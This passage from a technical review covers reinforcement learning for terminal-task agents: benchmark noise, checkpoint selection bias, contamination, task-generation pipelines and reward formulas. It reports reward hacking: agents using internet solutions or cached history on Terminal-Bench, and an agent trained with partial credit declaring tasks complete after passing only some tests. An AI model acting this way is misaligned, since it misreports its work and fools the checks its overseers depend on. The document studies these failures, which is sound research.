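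Yang and colleagues report scores of 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 64.0% after. These match 44 and 57 solved tasks out of 89, which is consistent with a single attempt at each task. If the two results are treated as independent, they differ by about two standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain by many points. Comparing the results task by task would give a stronger test. T1's 0.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 is far too small to show that T1 is better.

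### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and often publish the best one. If they choose it by its score on the benchmark they report, the reported score is too high on average, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance.

Suppose five checkpoints are equally capable and the random error in one pass has a standard deviation of 3 points, close to what Ivison and colleagues' margin implies. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear about 3.5 points better than it is. With twenty checkpoints, the average overestimate is about 5.6 points. The chance errors in test runs are largely independent even when neighbouring checkpoints behave alike. More passes per checkpoint reduce the bias. Running the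 chosen checkpoint again and reporting only the new result removes the bias from lucky attempts, but not any advantage the checkpoint has on those particular tasks.

Ivison and colleagues saved five checkpoints per run, chose the one with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, and reported its score on both Lite and version 2.1. This favors checkpoints whose Lite scores were raised by random error, so it inflates the reported Lite score, by up to about 2 points if the checkpoints were equally good. The untrained model's score wasn't selected this way, so the measured gain on Lite is inflated too, but that gain was 16 points and most of it would remain after a correction. The selection doesn't inflate the 2.1 score in the same way, because the random errors on Lite don't affect it.

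The same bias arises when developers use the test to choose a prompt, a harness or a learning rate, and their papers rarely report how many variants they tried.

### Overlap with training tasks

A model that has seen a test task or its solution during training may succeed from memory. Ivison and colleagues compared every run of 13 consecutive words in their training instructions with the instructions in Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench Lite, and found no sign of copying. This method catches copied text but misses paraphrases of the same problem. Yang and colleagues generated T1's training set from separate starting tasks and describe it as disjoint from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Neither measure covers the text that another company used to pretrain the base model.

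Terminal-Bench's files contain a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that helps people check training data for contamination, according to Epoch AI. Developers can search their data for the string and discard any document that contains it. This works only if developers choose to filter their data this way, and if whoever copied a task or posted a solution kept the string.

Agents can also find solutions during the test, because Terminal-Bench allows internet access. The Terminal-Bench team found several cases of cheating and reward hacking among version 2.0 submissions, and announced in its *leaderboard integrity update* that any attempt that uses a solution from the internet scores zero. Submitters must now provide a full record of every passing attempt. Since version 3.0, the instructions have also told agents not to search for solutions, a measure the team calls "surprisingly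 effective".

The steep fall in scores from version 2.1 to 3.0 cannot measure contamination, because the new tasks were meant to be harder. Tasks the base model has memorised are a smaller problem for reinforcement learning studies than for leaderboards, because they raise the score both before and after training. They could still exaggerate the gain if training makes the model better at using solutions it has already seen.

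## How training tasks are generated

Terminal-Bench has too few tasks to train on. In a standard training run by Ivison and colleagues, each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 would come up about 45 times. The model could memorise the answers instead of learning how to find them, which would make its benchmark score a poor measure of its ability. The tasks are also too hard for small models. Qwen2.5-7B solves about 2% of them, so in nearly every group of attempts, all would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

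Writing more tasks by hand is slow and expensive. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 93 contributors to the 229 tasks that the early versions of Terminal-Bench came from. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of human-written tasks and successful rollouts at hundreds to thousands of dollars per task, compared with about five cents for a task from its own pipeline. Developers therefore have language models write the tasks. The instruction, the sandbox and the tests must agree with each other, and the pipelines differ mainly in which of the three they produce first.

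### Endless Terminals: from a description to a tested task

Gandhi and colleagues' pipeline starts with the task description and has four stages. In the first, a program randomly picks a category (such as log analysis), a complexity level and a scenario (such as a data analyst processing spreadsheets), and a language model writes a matching instruction. The model also writes a hidden section with the exact file contents, paths and expected results. For a task that lists the checksums of all files in a folder, the hidden section would contain those files and the finished list.

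In the second stage, the model writes a container definition and tests that check the starting state, such as whether the files exist. The pipeline builds the container and runs these tests. If any fail, the model receives the error output and tries again, for up to three rounds. If tests still fail after that, the pipeline discards the task. The third stage produces the completion tests from the hidden section. These must fail in the untouched container, since otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.

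A task can pass all these checks and still be impossible. In the fourth stage, OpenAI's o3 model therefore attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. About half the candidates fail this filter, which leaves 3,255 tasks. If o3 has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, the task survives with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

The chance of passing the filter is 97% for *p* = 0.2, 56% for *p* = 0.05 and 15% for *p* = 0.01. The filter therefore removes many of the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it ties the difficulty of the set to o3's ability. The filter also cannot detect tests that are too lenient, because they only make success more likely. The remaining tasks are mostly easy for o3, which solved roughly half of them in all 16 attempts.

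Gandhi and colleagues trained three models on these tasks with PPO and a pass-or-fail reward. The OpenThoughts-Agent team had already fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B model on about 15,000 recorded rollouts. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Held-out generated tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
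| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is worth 1.1 points, so the gains there amount to about two, one and five tasks. The models learned the generated tasks well, but little of that carried over to harder tasks. The best model got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% of the benchmark tasks it never solved. It also solved no tasks in mathematics or machine learning, which Gandhi and colleagues think may reflect gaps in their pipeline's coverage. File operations are the largest category among their generated tasks.

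### TMax: sampling a specification

Ivison and colleagues tried to control coverage and difficulty. Their pipeline draws a specification from nine axes, then has Gemini 3 Pro write the instruction, files, container definition and tests to match it. The first three axes come from earlier work by Pi and colleagues.

| Axis | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 9 | security |
| Skill type | 4–7 per domain | web security |
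| Primitive skills | 20–40 per domain, of which 3–5 are drawn | computing checksums |
| Persona | 6–18 per domain | incident responder paged at 3 a.m. |
| Language | 8 | Rust |
| Task complexity | 4 | 30–60 commands |
| Command complexity | 3 | Bash, code and system services |
| Starting material | 7 | compiled program |
| Verifier | 5 | numerical threshold |

Even with the smallest number of options and only three primitive skills, one domain allows about 23 million combinations before counting skill types. Many of these would lead to similar tasks, but the variety still makes the generator less likely to repeat the same few. Each persona belongs to a domain so that the request fits the skills drawn with it.

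The simplest verifier compares the agent's output with a stored answer. The other four kinds, which Ivison and colleagues call graded, test behaviour. The first checks whether a measurement reaches a threshold, such as a 1.3-fold speedup of a program. The second runs the agent's program on random inputs and compares its output with that of a reference program. The third checks that a filter blocks every malicious file in a collection and leaves every harmless one intact. The fourth sends requests to a service the agent set up. Developers can make a task with a graded verifier easier or harder by changing the threshold or the number of inputs.

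The dataset has two versions. The June 2026 release, TMax-15K, has about 14,600 tasks. For the November revision, a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the tasks for defects such as weak tests and leaked answers, then rewrote faulty verifiers or cleaned up container images. Ivison and colleagues kept 12,440 patched tasks and 1,125 that the judge had found clean, for a total of 13,565, and dropped the rest. The judge did not check the patched tasks again. T1 and River, another project that trains terminal agents, used the June version, so their results do not reflect the repairs.

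### Breaking a system that works

A generator that starts from a blank description has to invent a plausible computer, and often produces a small and tidy one. CLI-Gym starts from real software instead. Lin and colleagues took 29 Python projects whose tests all passed and instructed an agent to break each installation in many ways. In one example, the agent overwrote 24 bytes in the headers of two system libraries. The data-analysis package pandas and some basic Linux commands then failed to load.

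The pipeline runs the project's tests after the damage. A repair must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that still pass. The agent that caused the damage summarises it as a list of container-building steps so that anyone can reproduce it, and a language model writes a problem report from the error messages. Of 4,066 sabotage attempts, 1,655 produced a task. The tests come from the software's maintainers, and a working state is known to exist. The agent attempting the repair may still be unable to restore that state if the damage destroyed information that it cannot recover or download.

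Strong models produced 417 successful rollouts on these repair tasks, but Lin and colleagues discarded 126 that took fewer than 20 steps or used leftovers such as cached version history as a shortcut. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the remaining 291 raised its score on Terminal-Bench 1.0 from 10.3% to 32.4%. With the number of rollouts fixed at 100, drawing them from more projects steadily raised the score.

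*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) also starts from open-source projects, but builds more general terminal tasks from them for its dataset, TerminalTraj. Two other datasets, SETA and Terminal-Lego, are based on questions with verified answers from sites such as Stack Overflow.

### Building on skills and old rollouts

Agent skills are short guides, usually written by people, that give an agent a goal, the conditions for pursuing it and a procedure, which together make up much of what a task needs. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 skills from public sites and kept 1,000. It also combined related skills into 76 workflows within a field and 237 across fields. A language model turned each skill or combination into an instruction, a plan for the sandbox and criteria for success. Other agents then built and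 checked the files, setup scripts and tests, with up to three rounds of repair. Of 6,884 accepted task descriptions, 5,723 became working environments.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how personas affect task variety. They generated 250 tasks from 50 skills and grouped tasks with similar scenarios. This produced 74 groups without personas and 145 with five personas per skill. Using 25 skills with ten personas each produced 153. Personas therefore considerably increase the variety of the stories around the tasks, although the underlying commands may vary less.

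Terminal-World fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on one rollout per environment, and the model scored 31.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pi and colleagues' model of the same size scored 27.0% after training on 490,500 examples. Both used the same teacher model, but Terminal-World also gave its teacher a step-by-step guide from the skill, so the tasks may account for only part of the difference.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) rebuilds environments from recordings of agents at work. A recording shows the contents of the files an agent opened and the changes it made. The pipeline restores each existing file to the earliest version in the recording and leaves out files the agent created, so that the task is unsolved again. For general terminal tasks, this recovers only 2.9 files on average. A second agent adds missing files and dependencies without solving the task, which raises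 the average to 22.4. A judge model then checks whether each environment contains enough to attempt the task, and 37,273 environments passed.

An environment allows new attempts and new tasks, whereas an old recording preserves only one solution, which may be bad. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 original rollouts, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 across two harnesses fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When a stronger model solved the same tasks again in the rebuilt environments, training on its rollouts gave 52.1%. The stronger teacher probably explains much of the gap, but it needed the environments to produce new rollouts.

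They also compared three ways of doubling a training set of about 17,600 rollouts. Training on the original set gave a score of 53.2%. Adding new environments raised it to 56.0%, adding a second task in each environment to 53.8%, and adding a second solution to each task to 53.9%. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the six test runs, the lead of new environments over new tasks is only slightly larger than its standard error. But CLI-Gym's result with more projects also favors new environments, so they are probably the better use of a limited budget.

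### Making solved tasks longer

When a model is asked to write a hard task, its solution often doesn't satisfy its own instruction. Li and colleagues avoid this in their pipeline, RST, by starting from a task with a working solution and extending the solution first. For example, a new step might check a configuration file and derive a value that a later step uses. The pipeline then changes the sandbox to support the longer solution, updates the tests and rewrites the instruction. It runs the new solution in a fresh sandbox and keeps the task only if all tests pass and the instruction covers what the tests check. Accepted tasks can go through the same process again.

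The order in which the instruction and solution are written affects how many candidate tasks pass validation. In a small trial over three rounds, 41.8% passed when the instruction came first and every round started from the original tasks. Writing the solution first raised this to 65.9%, and also building on the previous round's tasks raised it to 74.1%.

Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks from 639 starting tasks. The starting tasks came from TerminalWorld, which draws on recordings of real terminal sessions and is unrelated to Terminal-World. Between the first and last rounds, the median solution grew from 40 commands to 244, while the median instruction grew only from 85 words to 122. Within four attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of sampled tasks from round one, 20% from round six and 2.5% from round fifteen.

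Part of this fall comes from stricter grading. The median number of checks per task rose from 17 to 57. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 17 in 42% of attempts and all 57 in 5%. But the average share of checks passed also fell, from 97% to 17%, so the later tasks are much harder. They are also more alike. The median overlap between a task and the most similar task in the same round rose from 0.22 to 0.46, where 1 means identical.

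Unlike most of these projects, RST includes a reinforcement learning run. PPO raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.2% to 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 18.1% to 22.1% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and from 22.7% to 32.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of 100 tasks from the June version of TMax. The average training reward rose only from about 0.11 to just above 0.14, so the model still failed most of its training tasks.

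### Adjusting tasks to a solver

How hard a task is depends on the model attempting it. *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has other agents attempt each new task while the agent that wrote it can still revise it. The writing agent researches a real engineering problem on the web, writes the task and checks that it can solve the task itself. In one version of the method, three different models then try the task, and it qualifies if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. In the other, a designated stronger model must succeed and a weaker one must fail. If the task doesn't qualify, the writing agent reads the attempts, looks for shortcuts or unclear instructions, and revises the task, for up to 50 rounds.

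Only 19% of valid tasks met the strong-and-weak condition on the first try, but 96% did after revision. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on rollouts from each kind of task. The model scored 17.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when trained on tasks that had only passed validation, 24.0% with feedback from a single solver, 29.2% with three solvers, and 30.7% with the strong-and-weak pair.

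The strong-and-weak condition is noisy because each solver makes only one attempt per round. Two equally good solvers, each with a 50% chance of solving a task, would meet it a quarter of the time by luck. The condition may therefore select for moderate difficulty more than for a real difference between the solvers. Moderate difficulty would be enough for reinforcement learning, as long as the tasks are moderately difficult for the model being trained.

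With *G* attempts and a success probability of *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is:

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 15% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has a 48% chance. At a 10% success rate, the chances are 57% and 97%. Task difficulty therefore needs less precise calibration when groups are large.

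### Thirteen training sets under one recipe

Most of these projects tested their tasks by fine-tuning on a teacher's rollouts, and the teachers and base models differed, so their scores are weak evidence of which tasks are best for reinforcement learning. In November, Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 13 datasets with one reinforcement learning recipe. The datasets included TMax, Endless Terminals, CLI-Gym, RST, CalibForge, SETA, Terminal-Lego and TerminalTraj. They did not include Terminal-Universe because its developers had released no data.

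On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained models scored between 15.9% (TerminalTraj) and 29.6% (the revised TMax set), while the untrained model scored 20.5%. This supports the claim that a poor choice of tasks can waste a training run or even make the model worse. The error ranges of several sets overlap, including those of TMax and the runner-up, so the comparison doesn't support a ranking of the better sets.

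The number of tasks explains little of the difference in results. RST has almost three times as many tasks as TMax, and SWE-Smith more than four times as many, but neither did better. A run of 500 updates uses only 4,000 groups of attempts. Counting discarded groups, it probably goes through about 7,500 tasks, so most of a very large set goes unused.

Ivison and colleagues attribute TMax's result to its difficulty and its balance across domains. They define balance as:

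$$\text{Balance}=\frac{\exp(H)}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of domains (nine), and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of tasks in domain *i*. The score is 1 if all domains have equal shares and 1/9 if one domain has every task. The June version of their paper gives these figures for seven datasets, two of which have not been mentioned yet. TermiGen generates tasks from categories and examples, and OpenThinker-Agent adapted the NL2Bash commands. The June runs used an earlier harness, in which the untrained model scored 16.1% ± 3.7, so their scores are not comparable with November's.

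| Dataset | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash in one attempt | Domain balance | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax, June version | 42% | 0.998 | 28.8% ± 1.4 |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 0.481 | 25.5% ± 1.4 |
| TermiGen | 57% | 0.646 | 25.1% ± 1.9 |
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 0.283 | 25.1% ± 1.4 |
| OpenThinker-Agent | 51% | 0.292 | 25.1% ± 3.7 |
| SWE-Smith | 54% | 0.146 | 21.0% ± 0.5 |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 0.363 | 18.0% ± 0.0 |

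The most balanced set did best and the least balanced did poorly, but results for the sets in between don't rise steadily with balance. Endless Terminals and CLI-Gym gave almost the same result, although Gemini solves 92% of the tasks in one and 41% in the other. TerminalTraj is more balanced than CLI-Gym but scored seven points lower. TMax's near-perfect balance is also partly by design, since its pipeline samples the domains evenly.

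Difficulty for Gemini is a poor guide to difficulty for a 9-billion-parameter model, which could still learn a lot from Endless Terminals. The main drawback of easy tasks was the number of extra attempts they required. By the end of training, the model solved so many Endless Terminals tasks on every attempt that each update needed seven times the minimum number of attempts to find enough groups with both successes and failures.

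Ivison and colleagues offered another possible explanation in June. Their training runs were often unstable, so a dataset might do well because it keeps training stable for longer, regardless of what its tasks teach. Testing these explanations separately would require datasets that differ in only one property, and several training runs on each.

### Whether tasks must be proved solvable

TMax has no equivalent of the o3 filter. Its pipeline checks only that the container builds, so impossible tasks can reach training. These tasks waste computing time but do not teach the model wrong behavior, because a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the update. The trainer discards such groups and draws other tasks until the batch is full.

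In each update, Ivison and colleagues used eight groups of attempts and discarded about five to seven in which every attempt failed. They estimate that their model could solve roughly 60% of the sampled tasks. Over 500 updates, the discarded groups waste about 96,000 attempts by the small model. Filtering the 14,600 original tasks with sixteen attempts each would have taken about 234,000 attempts by a much stronger and more expensive model, so skipping the filter makes sense for a single run. A team planning many runs on the same tasks might spend less overall by filtering once, but it would lose some hard tasks that a better model could learn from later.

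This reasoning covers only tasks that nobody can pass. If a task has a faulty test that the agent sometimes passes for the wrong reason, it produces mixed groups and so does affect the model. A solvability filter would also keep that task.

Imitation has no such automatic correction, because fine-tuning gives weight to every rollout in the training set, including those from trivial tasks. This may explain why calibration helped so much in CalibForge's experiments, while uncalibrated TMax tasks did at least as well as CalibForge's in reinforcement learning.

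### A model that writes its own tasks

It is unclear whether training on tasks written or filtered by a strong model can take the student beyond that model. In November, Ivison and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B generate tasks and then trained the same model on them. The trained model scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 6.8 points above the untrained model and 2.3 points below the result with the revised TMax tasks. The 2.3-point gap is close to the measurement error.

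A model can plausibly write tasks that it cannot reliably solve, because it starts from the answer. To hide a fault in a server's configuration, it only has to write the faulty line, but the agent has to find it. The result also makes it less likely that TMax's gains came mainly from Gemini's knowledge leaking into the tasks. But the test covers only one model, and Ivison and colleagues don't know whether weaker or stronger ones would behave the same way. They also expect their pipeline to do poorly on tasks set in large codebases, which are hard to generate from scratch.

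## Turning test results into reward

At the end of an attempt, the verifier produces several test results, but the update requires a single number. The formula for combining them matters most on tasks the model rarely finishes, because it determines whether a half-finished attempt earns more reward than one that achieved nothing.

### Four reward formulas

Suppose a task has *N* tests and an attempt passes *P* of them. Let *b* be 1 if the attempt passes every test and 0 otherwise. Four ways to compute the reward are:

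$$r_{\text{all}}=b,\qquad r_{\text{fraction}}=\frac{P}{N},\qquad r_{\text{mix}}=0.5\,\frac{P}{N}+0.5\,b,\qquad r_{\text{count}}=\frac{P}{20}$$

Endless Terminals and TMax use the all-or-nothing reward. The fraction gives credit in proportion to the number of tests passed, and the mix reserves half the reward for passing every test. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried the mix in early experiments for their project River but used the all-or-nothing reward in their main runs. Yang and colleagues trained T1 with the count.

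In the login-server task, an agent that completes only the report passes three of the five tests. It earns 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, 0.6 under the fraction, 0.3 under the mix and 0.15 under T1's count. The table shows how each reward grows as the agent passes more tests.

| Reward | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
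| Mix with bonus | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| T1's count | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The update compares rewards with a baseline, so the differences within a row matter more than the values. If four attempts pass 1, 3, 3 and 4 of the five tests, they all earn zero under the all-or-nothing reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Under the fraction, their rewards average 0.55, which gives advantages of −0.35, +0.05, +0.05 and +0.25, so the update most strongly reinforces the attempt that passed the most tests. The extra reward for passing the fifth test also depends on the formula: it is 1 under all-or-nothing, 0.6 under the mix, 0.2 under the fraction and 0.05 under the count.

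Some trainers divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The fraction and the count then produce identical updates, because for attempts at one task they differ only by a constant factor. The choice of a count matters in T1 because Yang and colleagues don't do this division. They make one attempt per task and use a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, as the baseline.

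### Why T1 counts tests

Yang and colleagues compare an agent that passes 10 of 20 tests on a hard task with one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed gives both agents 0.5, although the first has probably done far more work. T1's reward, based on the number of tests passed, gives the first agent 0.5 and the second 0.1.

The larger reward changes how strongly each task influences the update. With the fraction-based reward, passing one more test adds 0.25 on the easy task and 0.05 on the hard one, while the count-based reward adds 0.05 on both. The larger reward does not teach the agent to prefer hard tasks, because the agent cannot choose its tasks and the critic's prediction can account for how many tests each one has.

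Most of T1's reward comes from tasks with many tests. Half of the training tasks have four tests or fewer, so even a perfect attempt at one of them normally earns at most 0.2. The average reward late in training was about 0.35, which means the other half must have supplied roughly 70% or more of the total.

This weighting makes sense only if each test represents a similar amount of work, which Yang and colleagues describe as an approximate design principle, not a guarantee. They have some basis for it, because the pipeline Li and colleagues used to generate the tasks extends the verifier whenever it extends the solution. But in the login-server task, two tests that each add 0.05 require very different amounts of work. Almost any attempt passes the test for a valid report with the right keys, while the test for new logins requires the agent to suspect a hidden fault, expose it and repair it.

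*Beyond Binary* (2026), a paper on code generation, describes a case in which this reverses the ranking of two programs. A problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. T1's formula would give A 4.5 and B 2.75, although only B has made progress on the hard tests. The extra weight the paper gives hard tests isn't enough to put B ahead, because there are so many easy tests. The paper's method therefore also reduces the weight of a test when many others are about as difficult. If the easy and hard groups counted equally, A would earn 0.9 and B 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

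The divisor, 20, is near the 90th percentile of test counts in T1's training set. Yang and colleagues keep it fixed so that the same result always earns the same reward. If they divided by the highest test count in each batch instead, one task with unusually many tests could shrink every other reward in that batch, and the critic would have to predict a quantity whose scale changed from step to step. With the fixed divisor, a task with 35 tests can earn a reward of 1.75.

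If the report of individual tests is missing or unreadable, T1 uses the all-or-nothing result, so that a solved task never scores zero. This makes the scale less consistent, because a complete solution to the login-server task would earn 0.25 with a readable report and 1 without one. Yang and colleagues found usable reports for 93% of the tasks they sampled, so the problem could affect a small but noticeable share of attempts.

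### All-or-nothing rewards compared with partial credit

Yang and colleagues turned to partial credit after a disappointing run with an all-or-nothing reward. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | TMax, June version | base model | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Count | RST | fine-tuned model | 49.4% | 59.9% |
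| Count | 15,000 tasks selected from RST | fine-tuned model | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The runs with the count gained much more, but they also used other tasks and a better starting model. The final run also added routing replay, which makes the training system use the same parts of the network as the system that generated the attempts. The critic in the all-or-nothing run started untrained, and in 30 of 58 recorded steps its predictions were worse than a constant guess. The count runs started with a critic already trained for one pass through the TMax tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the reward, which would take an all-or-nothing run with the same tasks, starting model and routing replay. The 64.0% is the highest score among the eleven checkpoints they tested on the benchmark itself, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

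TMax shows that partial credit isn't necessary. Ivison and colleagues used only all-or-nothing rewards, even with their graded verifiers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, their 9-billion-parameter model gained 9.1 points, their 2-billion model rose from 1.9% to 5.3%, and their 4-billion model rose from 15.5% to 24.6%. Their 27-billion model rose only from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is within measurement error.

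That last result suggests another explanation for T1's weak first run. Both models started near 44%, trained on versions of the TMax tasks with an all-or-nothing reward, and improved little. Models of that strength may have had little left to learn from these tasks, whatever the reward. The two runs used different harnesses and training methods, so this is only a possibility.

An all-or-nothing reward works best when the model solves a task about half the time. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on physics problems with images, points out that this reward produces the most variation between attempts once developers have selected problems of suitable difficulty. At a success rate of *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), the highest possible for any reward between 0 and 1 with the same average. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.02 at 2%. TMax stays closer to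 a 50% success rate because its trainer keeps only groups of attempts with mixed results. T1's selected tasks were often too hard for the model to complete, and the model made only one attempt per task, so there was no group to compare.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward better than the terminal projects do, because it trained multi-turn agents under matched conditions, with five random seeds per reward. The untrained model's average score was 0.522. Training with an all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 0.484, while a dense reward spread evenly over the attempt raised it to 0.563. The seed-by-seed difference between the two rewards is 0.079, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the dense reward's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage. The paper concludes that the benefit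 comes from having any difference in reward between attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. If that also holds for terminal tasks, the exact scale of T1's count may matter less than the partial credit it gives.

### When unfinished work earns too much

Partial credit can also teach an agent to leave tasks unfinished. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the mixed reward on TermiGen's tasks, after fine-tuning it on about 13,600 examples that covered a narrow range of skills. During training, the reward and scores on similar tasks rose, but scores on other benchmarks fell. Yao and colleagues found that the agent's attempts became shorter and that it often declared a task complete after passing only some of the tests.

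This happened even though the mix reserves half of its reward for full success. A likely reason is that the update can also reinforce stopping early. If most attempts pass one test of five and another passes three and then stops, the update makes stopping there more likely, along with the useful commands.

When Yao and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on a more varied set of 78,000 examples, benchmark scores improved with both the mixed and the all-or-nothing reward. They think the broader skills made it easier for the agent to finish tasks, so it relied less on stopping early. TermiGen's weak tests probably also contributed to the problem.

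For a new series of training runs, the T1 team later replaced the fixed 20 with a separate divisor for each family of similar tasks (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal-RSI*). Among 4,352 attempts, those that failed the task received 50.09% of all the reward. Of the failed attempts, 158 earned a reward of at least 1, and 48 passed every individual check that ran but missed the verifier's final condition.

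The team's replacement formula puts success first:

$$r=b+\frac{P}{P+D}$$

*D* is a positive number that the team sets for each family of tasks. The second term is always below 1, so every failure earns less than 1 and every success earns at least 1. Each additional test passed adds less than the one before. If *D* were 20, for example, passing three tests in the login-server task would earn 0.13 and passing all five would earn 1.2. A failed attempt that passed 35 tests would earn 0.64, compared with 1.75 under T1's original count.

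Applying this formula to the same attempts cut the share of reward going to failures from 50.09% to 28.72%. Rescoring old attempts shows how the formula distributes reward, but not whether training with it helps an agent finish more tasks. The second phase of training used the new formula, but it also reduced the agent's learning rate to one-fifth of its earlier value.

### Rewarding conduct during the attempt

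Developers can also reward or punish what an agent does during a task. To find habits that distinguish successful attempts, Yao and colleagues first defined twelve that a simple program could detect, then measured how well each predicted success on its own. The two best predictors were inspecting something shortly before finishing, which was linked to success, and issuing near-identical commands, which was linked to failure. Both were weak: using either one to pick the solved attempt from a pair of one solved and one unsolved would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

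Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward or penalty for each habit. They added it to the advantage from the test results:

$$\tilde A_{i,t}=A_{i,t}+s_{i,t}$$

Here *A<sub>i,t</sub>* is the ordinary advantage of token *t* in attempt *i*. For the repetition penalty, *s<sub>i,t</sub>* is −0.05 for every token in a repetitive turn and 0 elsewhere, and the total penalty per attempt is capped. A turn counts as repetitive if both its command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn. The output is included because agents often have good reason to run a command again. For example, rerunning a test after a repair brings no penalty if the output has changed enough.

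The penalty applies only to the offending turns, whereas a failed test lowers the advantage of the whole attempt. The penalty can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, as long as the trainer keeps the group.

The penalty for repetition made the agent repeat itself less and noticeably raised its average score on four benchmarks. The reward for checking made the agent check more often but did not improve its score, so Yao and colleagues left it out of the final River recipe. They conclude that checking is correlated with success but does not directly cause it.

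The definition of checking may be part of the problem. In the analysis of habits, an agent counted as checking its work if at least one of its last three commands before finishing was read-only, so listing a folder with `ls` would count even if it revealed nothing about the result. An agent can easily learn to add such a command, but choosing a check that would expose a fault is much harder. A simple rule can identify wasteful repetition more reliably, because repeating a command and getting the same output is wasteful in most situations. The comparison covers only one 8-billion-parameter model, and other definitions of checking might work better.

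### Penalties for length

T1 rewards the number of tests passed, not length, but an agent can earn more by continuing until it passes another test. In experiments with 27-billion-parameter models, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control. They tried several ways to discourage long attempts, including subtracting a penalty from the reward.

Such a penalty reduces the reward for each turn the agent takes. If the penalty were 0.005 per turn, for example, passing one more test would make up for at most ten more turns. A large penalty discourages the agent from attempting difficult steps, and a small one has little effect. In T1's experiments, the number of turns passed 50 and kept growing, although one would expect any such penalty to shorten attempts somewhat.

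Something other than the reward may have caused the growth. In another T1 run, failed summaries of the history made agents repeat work, and the average rose from 22 to 30 turns. Yang and colleagues point out that a length penalty would not fix this. River's penalty applies directly to repetition, so it doesn't lower the reward for long attempts in which every turn does something new.

Yang and colleagues trained the final 122-billion-parameter model without a length penalty. Its average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 during training and then levelled off, while its benchmark score improved. They take this as evidence that the extra turns were useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, T1 averaged 94.4 turns, three times as many as the model it started from. At least some of these were wasted, because on each of six failed tasks it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of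 time.

The mixed reward led River's agent to stop early, while T1's count led some agents to continue for too long. One possible reason is that continuing increases the reward only if the agent can still pass more tests. This would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that broader skills reduced early stopping, but no experiment has compared the two formulas on the same model and tasks.

### Rubrics and model judges

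Some instructions ask for work that no exact test can assess. If the login-server task also asked for a clear explanation of the attack for a manager, a program could check that the file exists and contains the right address, but not whether the explanation makes sense. Developers can have a language model judge such work. The judge may give one overall score, or it may apply a rubric, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. A common formula for a rubric reward is:

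$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the work meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. With equal weights, this is the same as the fraction of tests passed, except that a model decides whether each criterion is met.

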